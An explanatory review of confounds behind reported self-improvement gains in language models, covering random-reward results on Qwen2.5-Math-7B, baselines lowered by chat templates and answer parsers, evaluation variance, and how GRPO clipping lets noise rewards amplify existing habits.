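# Confounds in reported self-improvement results for language models

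## What a self-improvement result claims

Many papers on large language models report that a model improved itself, meaning that it scored higher on a test after training on its own outputs or with very little outside feedback. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on rewards decided by coin flip, and its score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more.

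A coin flip carries no information about mathematics, so the model cannot have learned mathematics from coin-flip rewards. The score rose because of a confound, which is something other than learning that would produce the same rise. The same confound may also affect experiments whose rewards look more sensible. Researchers have proposed several confounds for the coin-flip result, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on flawed rewards, treats the choice between them as open.

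The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a process that runs without people labelling or correcting data once it has started, and that repeats, with the output of each round feeding the next. The loop may still include outside parts, such as an automatic answer checker or a stronger teacher model. This is a loose standard, because a checker that holds all the correct answers supplies a good deal of information that the model did not produce.

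### The loop

Most of these methods run the same loop. The model samples answers to a set of questions, usually several per question, since it generates text with some randomness and its answers usually differ. Something judges the answers, and an update then changes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, to make answers like those judged good more likely. The researchers test the new model and often repeat the loop.

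The methods differ mainly in how they judge the model's output. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had a model write out solutions, kept those that ended in the known correct answer, and trained the model on them. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used no known answers and rewarded each sample that agreed with the majority of the model's samples. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) had the model score its own responses out of five and trained it to prefer its highest-scored response to its lowest. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) had the model write "self-edits", meaning the training data and sometimes the training settings for its own weight update. Results on a test after the update determined which self-edits to encourage.

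| Method | What judges the output | Test | Comparison score | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Known correct answers | CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice common-sense questions) | 36.6% | 72.5% |
| TTRL | Majority vote of the model's own samples | AIME 2024 (a mathematics contest) | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| Self-rewarding | The model's own marks out of five | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as judge | 9.9% | 20.4% |
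| Self-edits | Score on a task after the update | Questions about a passage, asked without the passage | 33.5% | 47.0% |

STaR's comparison score comes from the model before any fine-tuning, with a few worked examples in its prompt, while the self-rewarding model's comes from a version already trained on human-written examples. A reader who treats the two as equivalent starting points will misjudge how much the loop added.

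The judge can also be wrong. If a model's most frequent answer to a question is incorrect, majority voting rewards that answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the incorrect answer's share of the vote then grows from round to round. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is still no formal account of when such votes are reliable.

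STaR has a different weakness. It trains only on questions the model answered correctly, so questions the model always fails contribute nothing, and progress ends when the model stops solving new ones. Zelikman and colleagues worked around this by showing the model the correct answer as a hint, asking it to write reasoning that leads there, and training on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. This helps, but the hint comes from the answer key. Without the hint, the loop can only build on what the model already gets right some of the time, so the ability at the end may not be new.

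### What the scores measure

The "base model" here means the model as it stands before the training under study. (Elsewhere the phrase often has a narrower meaning, a model fresh from pretraining that nobody has yet taught to follow instructions.)

Several of the experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model answers a question, and a program compares only the final answer with the correct one, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that every step of a long solution therefore gets the same reward as its last line, so a flawed argument that reaches the correct answer still gets a reward of 1. Experiments with majority voting or coin flips use the same procedure but replace the correct answer with something weaker.

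The usual algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against the others the model gave to the same question. If the model gives eight answers and three earn a reward of 1, GRPO makes those three more likely and the other five less likely. If all eight earn the same reward, the question has no effect on the weights. If a coin flip decides each reward, whether an answer becomes more or less likely has nothing to do with its quality.

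These studies often use two mathematics tests, MATH-500 and AIME. MATH-500 has 500 competition-style problems that were public well before the models in these studies existed. AIME is an American contest that adds about 30 new problems each year. Using new problems is an advantage, but with only 30 of them, solving one more raises the score by more than three percentage points.

Researchers usually report pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is right. Zuo and colleagues estimate it by drawing 16 answers per question and taking the fraction that are correct. A second measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

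pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@1 and pass@128 can differ greatly for the same model. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 0.02, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts is about 0.92. Training that raised its success rate to 60% would raise pass@1 to 0.60, but would raise pass@128 only from 0.92 to nearly 1. In *Phantom Gains*, an audit of self-training methods, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) calculate that 128 failures in a row show only that the true success rate is probably below 2.3%, not that it is zero.

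### What a rise in score leaves open

If the researchers ran the base model and the trained model the same way and enough times, a higher score after training shows that the trained model gave more right answers under that one test procedure. The difference in scores does not show which problems the results changed on, or why.

A gain in average accuracy can also hide losses. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the STaR recipe for three rounds and tracked its results on 1,163 problems. Average accuracy rose by 5.6 points, but the model lost 106 problems it had solved before training. A copy without this training lost about eight by chance on the same tests. The study used problems that the model got right roughly half the time, which makes losses easier to see, so 106 overstates what an ordinary test would show.

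At least six things can lie behind a gain:

- The researchers measured the base model badly. A prompt that it handles poorly, or a grader that misses answers in an unexpected format, costs it points that training then gives back.
- Training got the model to use an ability it already had. The usual word for this is elicitation. A problem that the model solved one time in fifty becomes one that it solves most of the time.
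- The model's earlier training data contained the test questions or their answers, and the new training made it more likely to reproduce them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) advances this as a hypothesis about rewards unrelated to correctness: the training switches the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.
- The judge was too kind.
- The change was noise, from the randomness of sampling, from a short test, or from one lucky training run among several.
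- The model learned something.

The choice of which run to report is a source of noise. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one version of OLMo-2 sixteen times on random rewards, using the same pool of sampled answers each time. The best run improved from 13.5% to 80.0% on arithmetic word problems, but the average gain across all sixteen was 4.5 percentage points.

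A lenient judge during training does not always raise the reported score. In TTRL, the majority vote supplies the reward during training, but the final test uses the correct answers, so wrong votes should lower the score. The risk is greater when another model also does the final scoring. Yuan and colleagues had the model judge its own responses during training, then measured progress mainly with GPT-4 and partly with their own comparisons. If the model and GPT-4 both favor, say, longer answers, training can raise the scores both give without making the answers any better.

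A gain cannot be divided into points of bad measurement and points of learning, because the same points can have more than one explanation. In the coin-flip result, the model started from 49.4% and finished at 70.8%. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper by the chip company's research group, passes on the criticism that the starting score is about 15 points too low and should be 64.3%, which would leave a gain of 6.5 points. The starting score may have been low because the model could do the problems but the test prompt failed to bring that out. If so, training that brought it out is elicitation, and the same 15 points are both a measurement error and an elicited ability. Recall overlaps with elicitation in the same way, since a stored answer is also something the model had before training and used too rarely. Two research groups can therefore remove different confounds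 and both correctly find that most of the gain disappears. Forgetting has the opposite effect and can mask a real gain.

### A working test of learning

We can ask for evidence that the confounds would not produce. We count a gain as learning if it holds on problems the model cannot have seen, exceeds the best result available without training, and depends on the reward being informative.

Testing on unseen problems controls for recall, provided the problems are newer than the model's training data or freshly generated. AIME 2025 postdates every model that Shao and colleagues trained. On that contest, rewards other than true labels changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, while several of them raised it by 10 points or more on AIME 2024. Xu and colleagues call MATH-500 thoroughly contaminated, so it does not control for recall. TTRL also trains on the test questions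 themselves, though without their answers. Zuo and colleagues trained a model on one benchmark and tested it on the others, and its scores rose there too. This is decent evidence against narrow overfitting, but it does not address recall if the other benchmarks were also in the pretraining data.

Comparing a trained model with the best untrained result corrects for low starting scores. In a critique of several RLVR papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples before the question and requires no training. Majority voting, which samples many answers and takes the most common one, is another fair baseline. Zuo and colleagues report that a model trained with TTRL exceeded the majority-vote accuracy of the model it started from. The margin must also be larger than the difference between two tests of an untrained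 copy, known as a frozen control.

Researchers can easily check whether the reward has to be informative by repeating the training with random rewards and measuring how much of the gain remains, but for a long time few did. *Spurious Rewards*, in its ICML 2026 version, recommends this as a routine control. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, most of the gain remained, and only 7.7 of the 29.1 points depended on the reward being correct. In the same study, only correct rewards gave the OLMo2 models a large gain. For a method like STaR, the equivalent check would be to train on the model's solutions whether or not they reached the correct answer.

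None of these conditions is enough by itself. Mao and colleagues used synthetic arithmetic problems, so the models had not memorised them, and some models still improved with random rewards. That result meets the condition of unseen problems but not that of an informative reward.

Some researchers would not call it a failure when training only draws out ability a model already has. Mao and colleagues treat a gain from random rewards as a measurement of "dormant capability", which is real but which the model's ordinary score does not reflect. Anyone who wants correct arithmetic is still better off after the training. Yuan and colleagues say their own method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and they do not present this as a defect. Shao and colleagues, in the 2026 revision of their paper, take the stricter view that such gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.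 "Improvement" can therefore mean either drawing out existing ability or adding new ability, and the two should lead to different results as training continues. A loop that draws out existing ability should slow down as that ability runs out, while a loop that teaches the model something new might keep going.

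## Baselines set too low and gains from answer format

Several ordinary choices in how researchers prompt a base model and grade its output can lower its score for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Training under the same conditions can recover the lost points, and researchers may mistake the gain for better reasoning.

### How a starting score comes out too low

Chat assistants receive each question inside a chat template, fixed text that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, often preceded by a general instruction (the system prompt). Developers train assistants on text in this form. Pretraining uses mostly web pages, books and code, so the template is unfamiliar to a model that has had no further training. Worked examples in the prompt would help, since the model could copy their layout, but researchers often test zero-shot (without examples).

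Accuracy also depends on the cap on answer length, which is counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). A solution that reaches the cap before its last line has no final answer to mark. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, varied the cap for three models and found that lower caps reduced accuracy, especially on problems that need long solutions.

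A program called a parser finds the answer in the model's output. If the parser accepts only an answer inside a LaTeX box, a model that ends with "so there are 7 such values" gets no credit for a correct solution. A parser that compares text character by character may also reject 1/2 where the answer key has 0.5.

Temperature controls how often the model departs from its most probable next token. At a temperature of zero, called greedy decoding, the model always picks that token. No single temperature suits every model. Hochlehnert and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 on nine models that other groups had already trained for reasoning. Accuracy varied by up to 15 points, and the best scores came at higher temperatures. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, however, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on MATH-500 with greedy decoding and an average of 68.5%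 over 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

A little arithmetic shows how much a format problem can do. Let c be the chance that the model's working reaches the right answer, and r the chance that the parser can read that answer. Then

measured score = c × r.

With c = 0.70 and r = 0.70, the model scores 49%. Training that raises r to 1 and leaves c unchanged raises the score to 70%, a gain of 21 points with no change in the mathematics. We chose these numbers to resemble the coin-flip result. Nobody has shown that the coin-flip gain came entirely from r, but making answers readable could by itself produce a gain of that size.

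Guessing can also raise scores. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a 2025 position paper, proposes that training can turn abstentions into confident answers. Because a blank and a wrong answer both score zero, a model that starts guessing where it used to give no answer can raise its score but not lower it. The paper also warns of unequal budgets, where the trained model is allowed more than the baseline during testing, for example more attempts or more tokens.

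### The chat template and Qwen2.5

Wu and colleagues measured the template's effect by running several models on MATH-500 with and without the official chat template. Every run used greedy decoding and a cap of 4,096 tokens. "Instruct" marks the versions that the developers had trained further on conversations in the template.

| Model | Score without template | Score with template | Cost of template |
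|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2% | 50.6% | 21.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.6% | 40.0% | 27.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6% | 82.2% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8% | 72.2% | 0.6 points |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.6% | 38.8% | 4.8 points |

The template lowered the scores of the two base models by more than 20 points each and hardly affected the Qwen instruct versions. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the drop almost exactly matches the 21.4 points that Shao and colleagues gained by training the same model on random rewards. The match is partly luck, but the two studies did start from nearly the same score. Shao and colleagues tested with Qwen's default system prompt and started from 49.4%, 1.2 points below Wu and colleagues' score with the template. Training on random rewards raised the score to 70.8%, slightly below the untrained model's score without the template.

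Wu and colleagues also repeated the training runs with the original set-up and compared the results with the untemplated score. They conclude that the gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B largely reflect adaptation to the template, and that the trained model only reaches the level the untrained one reaches without it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, whose score barely drops with the template, gained only marginally from the same training. We would expect this if training mostly recovered the performance lost to the template, but also if the instruct model's earlier training had already brought out whatever the random rewards bring out, so the instruct result cannot distinguish between these explanations.

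They also attribute the recovered points to recall of memorised problems, based on separate tests for leakage. If they are right, 72.2% overstates the model's ability on new problems. It is still the fair baseline, because the trained model has memorised the same problems.

The template probably harms ordinary problem-solving as well as recall. Wu and colleagues found no sign that Qwen had memorised LiveMathBench, a set of 100 newer problems, yet the template lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on it from 9.5% to 5.8%. That is a drop of fewer than four problems, so the evidence is weak.

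Removing the template does not always fix a low baseline. The pretrained Llama3.1-8B has no official template, and it scored 1.6% on MATH-500 in tests by Wu and colleagues. Its instruct version, which had the same pretraining, scored 43.6%. The 1.6% may reflect how the model responds to a bare question more than its mathematical ability. OLMo2-7B, which started at 9.0% in tests by Shao and colleagues, may have scored low for the same reason, and a good deal of its large gain from correct rewards may come from learning the answer format.

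Format can also interfere with the training itself. The Qwen Pilot team at Alibaba (2026) described a reproduction of reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B, starting from the pretrained model. The recipe asked for the final answer after the word "Answer:", but the model had learned in earlier training to put it in a LaTeX box. The team found that the unfamiliar format hindered training, and that prompts closer to what the model had seen before gave noticeably steadier reasoning. A training method can therefore look better or worse depending on how well its prompt suits the model, and a comparison between two methods with different prompts partly measures the effect of the prompts.

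### Placeholder text against training

Shao and colleagues report an odder result in a post under the name of the Spurious Rewards team. When they replaced the evaluation prompt for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with mock-Latin placeholder text generated by a LaTeX command, the model's score on MATH-500 rose by 19.4 points without any change to its weights.

The post's 19.4-point gain from filler can be compared with the paper's 21.4-point gain from random rewards because both are measured against Qwen's default system prompt, with which the untrained model scored 49.4% in the paper's main experiments. Adding 19.4 points to that baseline gives about 68.8% for the untrained model with filler, compared with 70.8% for the model after 300 steps of training on random rewards. The two-point difference is ten problems out of 500, which is small enough to be chance.

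The filler also beat the prompts from two other groups, SimpleRL-Zoo and Hochlehnert and colleagues. Here are the scores for this one model, lowest first, with the untrained ones together:

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, default system prompt | 49.4% | Shao and colleagues |
| Untrained, chat template, greedy | 50.6% | Wu and colleagues |
| Untrained, standardised test with tuned settings | 64.3% | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
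| Untrained, answer made to open with a line about using Python | 64.4% | Shao and colleagues |
| Untrained, no template, sampled | 68.5% | Wu and colleagues |
| Untrained, filler text in the prompt | about 68.8% | Spurious Rewards team |
| Untrained, no template, greedy | 72.2% | Wu and colleagues |
| Trained on random rewards | 70.8% | Shao and colleagues |
| Trained on correct answers | 78.5% | Shao and colleagues |

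The untrained scores span 22.8 points, more than the gain from random rewards. Compared with the highest untrained score, 72.2%, the model trained with random rewards scored 1.4 points lower, and the model trained with correct rewards scored 6.3 points higher. These comparisons are rough because the scores come from different laboratories. The 7.7-point gap between correct and random rewards is more reliable, because Shao and colleagues trained both models from the same starting point and tested them the same way.

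Shao and colleagues forced each response to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", although the model could not run code. This raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 15.0 points and that of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 24.2, but lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4 points and that of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6. A prompt can evidently change how a model approaches a problem, for better or worse, as well as how it writes down the answer. In the formula above, it can change c as well as r, so some of what looks like format repair is elicitation.

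Shao and colleagues argue that prompts do not explain away their result, reporting that the gains from spurious rewards hold across several prompts even though the starting score varies widely. This fairly answers the charge that they picked one unlucky prompt, but it does not show how large the gain is when the baseline gets the best prompt available. The table suggests that it would be small for random rewards.

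### A review of seven papers

To see how widespread the problem was, Chandak and colleagues examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including *Spurious Rewards*, one paper on training with a single example, and three on rewarding a model's own confidence. For each, they compared the untrained model's reported score with Qwen's official figures or the standardised ones from Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the papers, the reported score was so far below those figures that the size of the improvement was unclear. In quite a few, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when properly tested.

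*Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?* criticizes how several papers tested their models, according to a second-hand account by the blogger Baobao Algorithm Notes. One of the confidence papers tested on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, using an output format that the untrained model failed to follow. With boxed answers, the untrained model outscored the trained one. A paper on INTUITOR, a method that rewards the model for being certain, tested the untrained model zero-shot and in a poor format. With worked examples, the untrained model matched or beat the trained version. The review also objects to the use of a temperature of 0 or 0.1 in three other papers.

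The objection about temperature is the weakest of these, because Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B performs better at temperature zero. A low temperature does lower the performance of some models, but only testing each model in these papers could show whether it did so there.

The review's main limitation, which Chandak and colleagues concede, is that it compares Qwen's official few-shot figures with scores from trained models, some of which were tested zero-shot. Worked examples can help an untrained model with the method as well as the layout, so a trained model without examples may score lower than an untrained model with them even if it learned something from training. Chandak and colleagues call the comparison not fully fair, but defend it on the ground that adding examples to a prompt takes no effort. That is a good reply to a claim that training was worth the effort, but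 a weaker one to a claim that training changed what the model can do unaided. The limitation does not apply to the best-known case, because the 64.3% that they compare with the 49.4% in *Spurious Rewards* comes from a zero-shot test.

Another problem is that the reviewers compared published numbers without rerunning the models. A better test procedure might raise the trained model's score too. If it added 15 points to both scores, the gain would be as large as first reported. Graphcore's short review subtracts the same 15 points from every gain in an early version of *Spurious Rewards*, which leaves no gain from a reward that checks only the format. This assumes that better testing would not raise the trained models' scores. It would probably raise them less than the untrained model's, because the trained models have already adapted to the bad prompt, but the increase need not be zero.

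The official figures are not always comparable either. Qwen reported 55.4% for the pretrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four worked examples, but on the full MATH test, not the 500-problem subset. That figure is closer to 49.4% than to 64.3%, but it does not show which is right for MATH-500. The review gives good reason to doubt the size of many reported gains, though it does not establish that they are zero.

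### Testing both models the same way

Hochlehnert and colleagues reran the models from before and after training in the same evaluation program. They tuned the settings for each model, chose an output-length cap to suit each model family, and averaged results over three runs on MATH-500 and ten on the AIME contests.

Some gains remained when all the models were evaluated on the same test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning, and three versions that other groups had trained with it scored 76.5%, 76.9% and 79.4%, a gain of 12 to 15 points. On the newer AIME 2025, the original model averaged 8.7% and the trained versions averaged 7.8%, 8.8% and 10.7%, with standard deviations of around three points, so the training made no visible difference. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to older tests.

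Other gains were not reproduced. The Open-RS models started from a small model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason, and their developers reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on several tests. In the new runs, the starting model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 and the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, with no significant improvement. DeepScaleR, which another group trained from the same starting model, did improve on it in the new runs, scoring 37.0% on AIME 2024 and 30.3% on AIME 2025, where the starting model scored 22.3%.

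Hochlehnert and colleagues also measured how much scores vary when the model stays the same. They ran nine models twenty times each, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the sequence of random choices during sampling. Scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, a setting that restricts sampling to the most probable tokens, moved scores by up to 8 points. Running the same model on five computing clusters with different hardware also changed scores on AIME 2024 by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds. They describe the differences between evaluation programs as generally one or two points, though one of the two models they compared scored 22.2% in one program and 17.7% in the other.

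The published papers differ on nearly all of these settings. Among the models that Hochlehnert and colleagues list, one group scored AIME 2024 from a single greedy answer per problem with a cap of 3,000 tokens, while another sampled 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6 and allowed 32,768 tokens. A researcher who copies a baseline from another paper also adopts all of its settings. *Checking the Checkers* lists differences in prompts, models and algorithm details among the reasons the dispute over random rewards remains open.

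### Whether format repair counts as improvement

A defender of these methods can reply that reliably following the format makes a model better. People use assistants through chat templates, and software needs answers it can read, so a model that solves a problem but makes the answer hard to find, or rambles until it hits the token limit, is of little use to either.

This is right, and it supports the claim that the trained model is more dependable under the prompt it trained on, but not that it reasons better. The gains end once every answer is readable.

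A method's usefulness also depends on whether something simpler, such as changing the prompt, would achieve the same result. Where the template is unavoidable, the natural comparison is with ordinary instruction training, which teaches a model to work inside the template. In tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, Qwen's own instruct version of the 7B mathematics model scored 82.9% on MATH-500, above all three versions trained with reinforcement learning. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, however, the reinforcement-learning model Open Reasoner Zero scored 83.9%, against 77.1% for the instruct version. Most of the methods they tested did not beat the instruct versions. The comparison favours Qwen somewhat, because its developers had far more data and computing power for training the instruct versions than most academic groups have.

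### Tuning the baseline as hard as the method

Researchers usually spend weeks adjusting a training method but use the first workable prompt for the baseline. To control for this, they can put the same effort into the baseline by testing the untrained model with and without its chat template and worked examples, with several instructions, at several temperatures including zero, and with an output limit long enough for it to finish. The parser should accept any correct form of the answer. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the sampling settings separately for each model and then holding them fixed across tests. They also recommend at least ten runs on a test as small as AIME.

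The prompt search has to use different problems from the final test. If someone tries fifty prompts on MATH-500 and keeps the best, its score will overstate the untrained model's ability, just as the best of fifty training runs overstates the gain from training. The filler prompt may have benefited from this kind of selection. The trained model needs the same search with the same number of attempts, or the comparison will favor the untrained model.

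The most informative approach is to test both models twice, once under the prompt used in training and once under the best settings found for each. If the trained model leads only under the training prompt, training mostly fixed the answer format. If it leads by a similar margin under both, a low baseline does not explain the lead. For the coin-flip model, the published scores suggest a lead of 21.4 points under the training prompt and about zero under the best prompt, but they omit the coin-flip model's score with the template off, which the comparison needs.

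Other researchers can fill in such gaps only if they have the model weights or, failing that, the individual answers behind each score. Chandak and colleagues ask authors to release both. With the answers alone, anyone could rerun a more forgiving parser on the untrained model's output and count the correct solutions that had been scored zero.

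## Random and wrong rewards that raise scores

A low baseline gives a model room to improve, but it doesn't explain why random rewards would raise its score, since they favour no answer over any other. Shao and colleagues found that rewarding wrong answers raised scores too. Other groups have since disagreed over whether the training algorithm, the model or chance caused the gains.

### Five rewards on one model

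The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics questions with known answers, and changed only the reward rule. At each step, the model answered 64 questions 16 times each, and the training code made eight weight updates from these 1,024 answers, using 128 at a time. The scores below are for MATH-500 after 300 steps. The model scored 49.4% before training.

| Reward | When an answer earns 1 | Gain | Final score |
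|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | It matches the correct answer | 29.1 points | 78.5% |
| Majority vote | It matches the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 points | 76.5% |
| Wrong labels | It matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 points | 73.5% |
| Random | A coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 points | 70.8% |
| Format | It contains a LaTeX box with something inside | 13.8 points | 63.2% |

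Shao and colleagues report the same gains for true labels and random rewards in the February 2026 revision of their paper. The other three figures come from the first version (June 2025).

To build the wrong-label reward, Shao and colleagues kept only the questions on which the model's majority answer was wrong, and rewarded any response that matched that answer. The labels are therefore mistakes that the model was already likely to make. They conjecture that many of these labels are close to the true answer, and that most of the reasoning behind them is therefore sound. They also point out that a response must end in a readable answer to earn any reward, so the wrong-label reward works partly like the format reward. This format effect cannot be the whole explanation, because wrong labels gained 10.3 points more than the format reward did.

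The format reward did worse than coin flips, possibly because once all 16 answers to a question contain a box, they earn the same reward and the question stops affecting the weights. Coin flips keep giving answers different rewards, so they keep updating the weights until the run ends.

Shao and colleagues gave each answer a reward of 1 at random, with probability 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.001. Every setting eventually raised the score by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. At 0.001, about one of the 1,024 answers in each step earns a reward, so on average 63 of the 64 questions have no effect on the weights. A probability of zero left the score unchanged.

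The advantage of true labels depends on the test. On AIME 2024, training with true labels raised the score by 15.3 points, while the format, wrong-label and random rewards each raised it by about 10. On AIME 2025, true labels led clearly, and most of the gains from the other rewards disappeared. Shao and colleagues suggest that these newer problems are less similar to Qwen's pretraining data, so rewards that only draw out existing knowledge help less.

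### Other model families

Shao and colleagues repeated the training on eight more models. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward, even wrong labels, except the random one. The two OLMo2 models gained significantly only from true labels and stayed roughly flat under spurious rewards. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gained from true labels and majority votes, but stayed flat or got worse under the less informative rewards. Models from the same family behaved alike, which the team attributes to similar pretraining data.

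They also ran two published methods, TTRL and one-shot RL (which trains on a single example), on the same ten models. Both gave strong gains on Qwen models, about as large as those from true labels, but often gave none on the others. These results are a reason to be wary of research that tests only on Qwen, but they are weaker evidence that the methods fail on other model families. They kept TTRL's original settings for every model because they lacked the computing power to tune them. Their version of one-shot RL also left out an optional term, and their Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.8% on MATH-500, compared with 71.2% for the model released by the method's inventors. If a change of settings can lower a Qwen model's score by 16 points, poor settings may explain some of the failures on Llama and OLMo2.

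Earlier reinforcement learning also affects how much a model improves. Qwen's own instruct models barely improved under any reward in this set-up, even one based on true labels. Shao and colleagues conjecture that such models have already gained what this kind of training can give them.

### Why coin flips should teach nothing

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to raise its average reward. If a fair coin sets every reward to 0 or 1, every model's expected reward is 0.5, so changing the weights can't raise it.

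The mathematics gives the same result. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and R for the reward. The policy gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights on average, is

gradient = E[ R · ∇ log π(y|x) ],

where E is the average over questions and sampled answers, and ∇ log π(y|x) is the change to the weights that makes answer y more likely. A coin flip is independent of the answer, so the average splits into two factors, E[R] · E[∇ log π(y|x)]. The second factor is always zero. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the changes that make some answers more likely must cancel against those that make others less likely.

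GRPO's comparison within each group turns the raw reward into an "advantage":

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If 8 of 16 answers earn a reward of 1, those eight get an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, and when coin flips decide the rewards, every answer has the same chance of a high or low advantage. Shao and colleagues point out that if most of the rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalised ones are too. This rules out the explanation that random rewards help because they mostly reward correct answers.

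Mao and colleagues prove more generally that a reward carries no information about which answers are correct if it is independent of the question, the answer and everything earlier in the run. Replacing the answer key with a different one would not change the probability of any training run. The proof requires that nobody uses the answer key to decide which run to keep or when to stop.

Even when updates average to zero, each one pushes the weights in some direction, so a single run is a random walk, and its score can end up well above or below where it started. The average score over many runs can also change, because a zero average gradient keeps it flat only to a first approximation, for small steps. Chen and colleagues calculate, for example, that random rewards without clipping still change how evenly a model spreads its probability, by an amount proportional to the square of the learning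 rate. Such small effects may add up over thousands of updates.

### How clipping breaks the balance

Sampling answers is slow, so GRPO makes several updates from each batch. After the first update, the model that it is training differs from the model that produced the answers. GRPO tracks the difference with a ratio for each token,

ρ = probability under the current model / probability under the model that produced the answer,

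and maximises, summed over tokens,

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ).

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. Shao and colleagues used ε = 0.2, so the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. If an answer has a positive advantage, training raises the probability of its tokens, but the objective stops growing once a token's ratio passes 1.2, which removes the incentive to raise that token's probability further. If the advantage is negative, the incentive to lower the probability ends once the ratio falls below 0.8. Clipping doesn't set a hard limit, because updates meant for other tokens can still move a token's ratio outside the range.

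The limit is a percentage, so it allows larger absolute changes to outputs that are already likely. An output with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.60 before the push ends, while one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Under true rewards, this makes a model slower to discover good answers that it rarely gives. The effect under random rewards is less obvious, since the same percentage also limits how far each output can fall.

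Shao and colleagues derive it by looking at which pushes remain. Between 0.8 and 1.2, positive and negative advantages both act, and on average they cancel. Above 1.2, clipping has switched off the positive ones, so only the negative ones act and the token's probability comes back down. Below 0.8, only the positive ones act and it comes back up. The average gradient for a token is therefore

- +μ∇ρ if ρ is below 0.8,
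- 0 if ρ is between 0.8 and 1.2,
- −μ∇ρ if ρ is above 1.2,

where μ is a positive number that depends on the typical size of the advantages. The gradient is no longer zero, even though the rewards are still pure noise.

Clipping pulls a token's probability back towards its old value once it has moved more than 20% in either direction. This favours likely tokens because a probability cannot exceed 1. A token at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to pass its upper limit, so clipping can pull it up but never down. The same holds for any token above about 0.83. A token at 0.02 can be pulled either way, because its limits are 0.016 and 0.024. Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping protects likely tokens and holds back unlikely ones, so over successive rounds the model concentrates on what it already tends to do.

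On this account, clipping amplifies every model's existing habits, and scores rise only if those habits tend to produce correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often solves problems by writing Python-like code, and its answers are more often correct when it does. The OLMo2 and Llama models have no comparably useful habit, which would explain why random rewards help one family of models and not another.

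### Training with clipping switched off

If clipping causes the gain, the gain should disappear without it. Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. They deleted the clip function from the code, enlarged each update to use all 1,024 answers, or sampled only 128 answers per step. The last two changes leave one update per batch, so the current model is identical to the model that produced the answers, every ratio is 1, and clipping has no effect.

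With clipping, random rewards raised the score by about 21 points, and the average probability of the model's tokens rose during training. Without clipping, that probability stayed roughly constant, and the score did not rise reliably over 650 steps with any of the three methods of removing clipping. In repeat experiments with several random seeds, runs with clipping improved consistently, and runs without it showed no meaningful improvement on average.

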